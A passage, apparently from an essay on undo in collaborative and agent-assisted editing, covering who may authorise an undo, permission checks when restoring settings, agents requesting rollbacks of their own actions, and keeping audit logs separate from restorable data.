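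### Who may order an undo?

An undo changes shared data, so it needs authority like any other change. DistEdit lets people undo either their own latest change or the whole group's, but Prakash and Knister suggest that group undo could be limited to a special mode where everyone sees the same text and takes turns. Weiss, Urso and Molli (2012), in *An Undo Framework for P2P Collaborative Editing*, built an editor that lets any user undo any modification, partly because users might otherwise be left with malicious content. *Undo as concurrent inverse in group editors* separates the mechanism for undoing a change from the policy on what people may undo, so a company can change the policy without changing the mechanism.

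A reasonable policy for the payment terms would let the employee who started the agent undo its work wherever nobody has built on it. Her colleague would decide about the field he changed, and the head of purchasing would settle any disagreement. The policy might also let anyone stop the agent, since stopping it destroys nobody's work.

Before running an undo, the software should check that the user has permission to make the resulting changes, whatever the command is called. Suppose the company withdraws a former contractor's access to a folder at 11:00, and at noon somebody restores the folder's settings from 10:30. The contractor can open the folder again. The person who ordered the restore has in effect shared the folder, so she should need permission to share it. Ding and colleagues list rollback among the new ways to attack an agent system, and an attacker could use this kind of restore.

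Agents may also ask to undo their own actions. In Yu and colleagues' system, the agent can only request a rollback, and a separate language model decides whether to grant it. In an office, an agent could reasonably reverse its own change a moment later if nobody else had touched the data, but it should have to ask once someone else has.

It also matters how a system records an undo. DistEdit adds each undo to the end of its list of changes and leaves the original in place, so people can also undo an undo. In Git, `revert` adds a new commit that reverses an old one, while `reset` can drop the old one from the branch. An auditor would much prefer `revert`. The log also has to survive the recovery, so it shouldn't be part of the data that a rewind restores. Brown and Patterson kept their record of requests on a separate storage volume from the mail.

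A useful entry for the 10:00 undo would list who ordered it, the ID of the agent's run, the 39 suppliers that went back to 30 days, and the one the software skipped. The colleague should receive a notice about supplier 17, since he is most likely to know whether 45 days is right.
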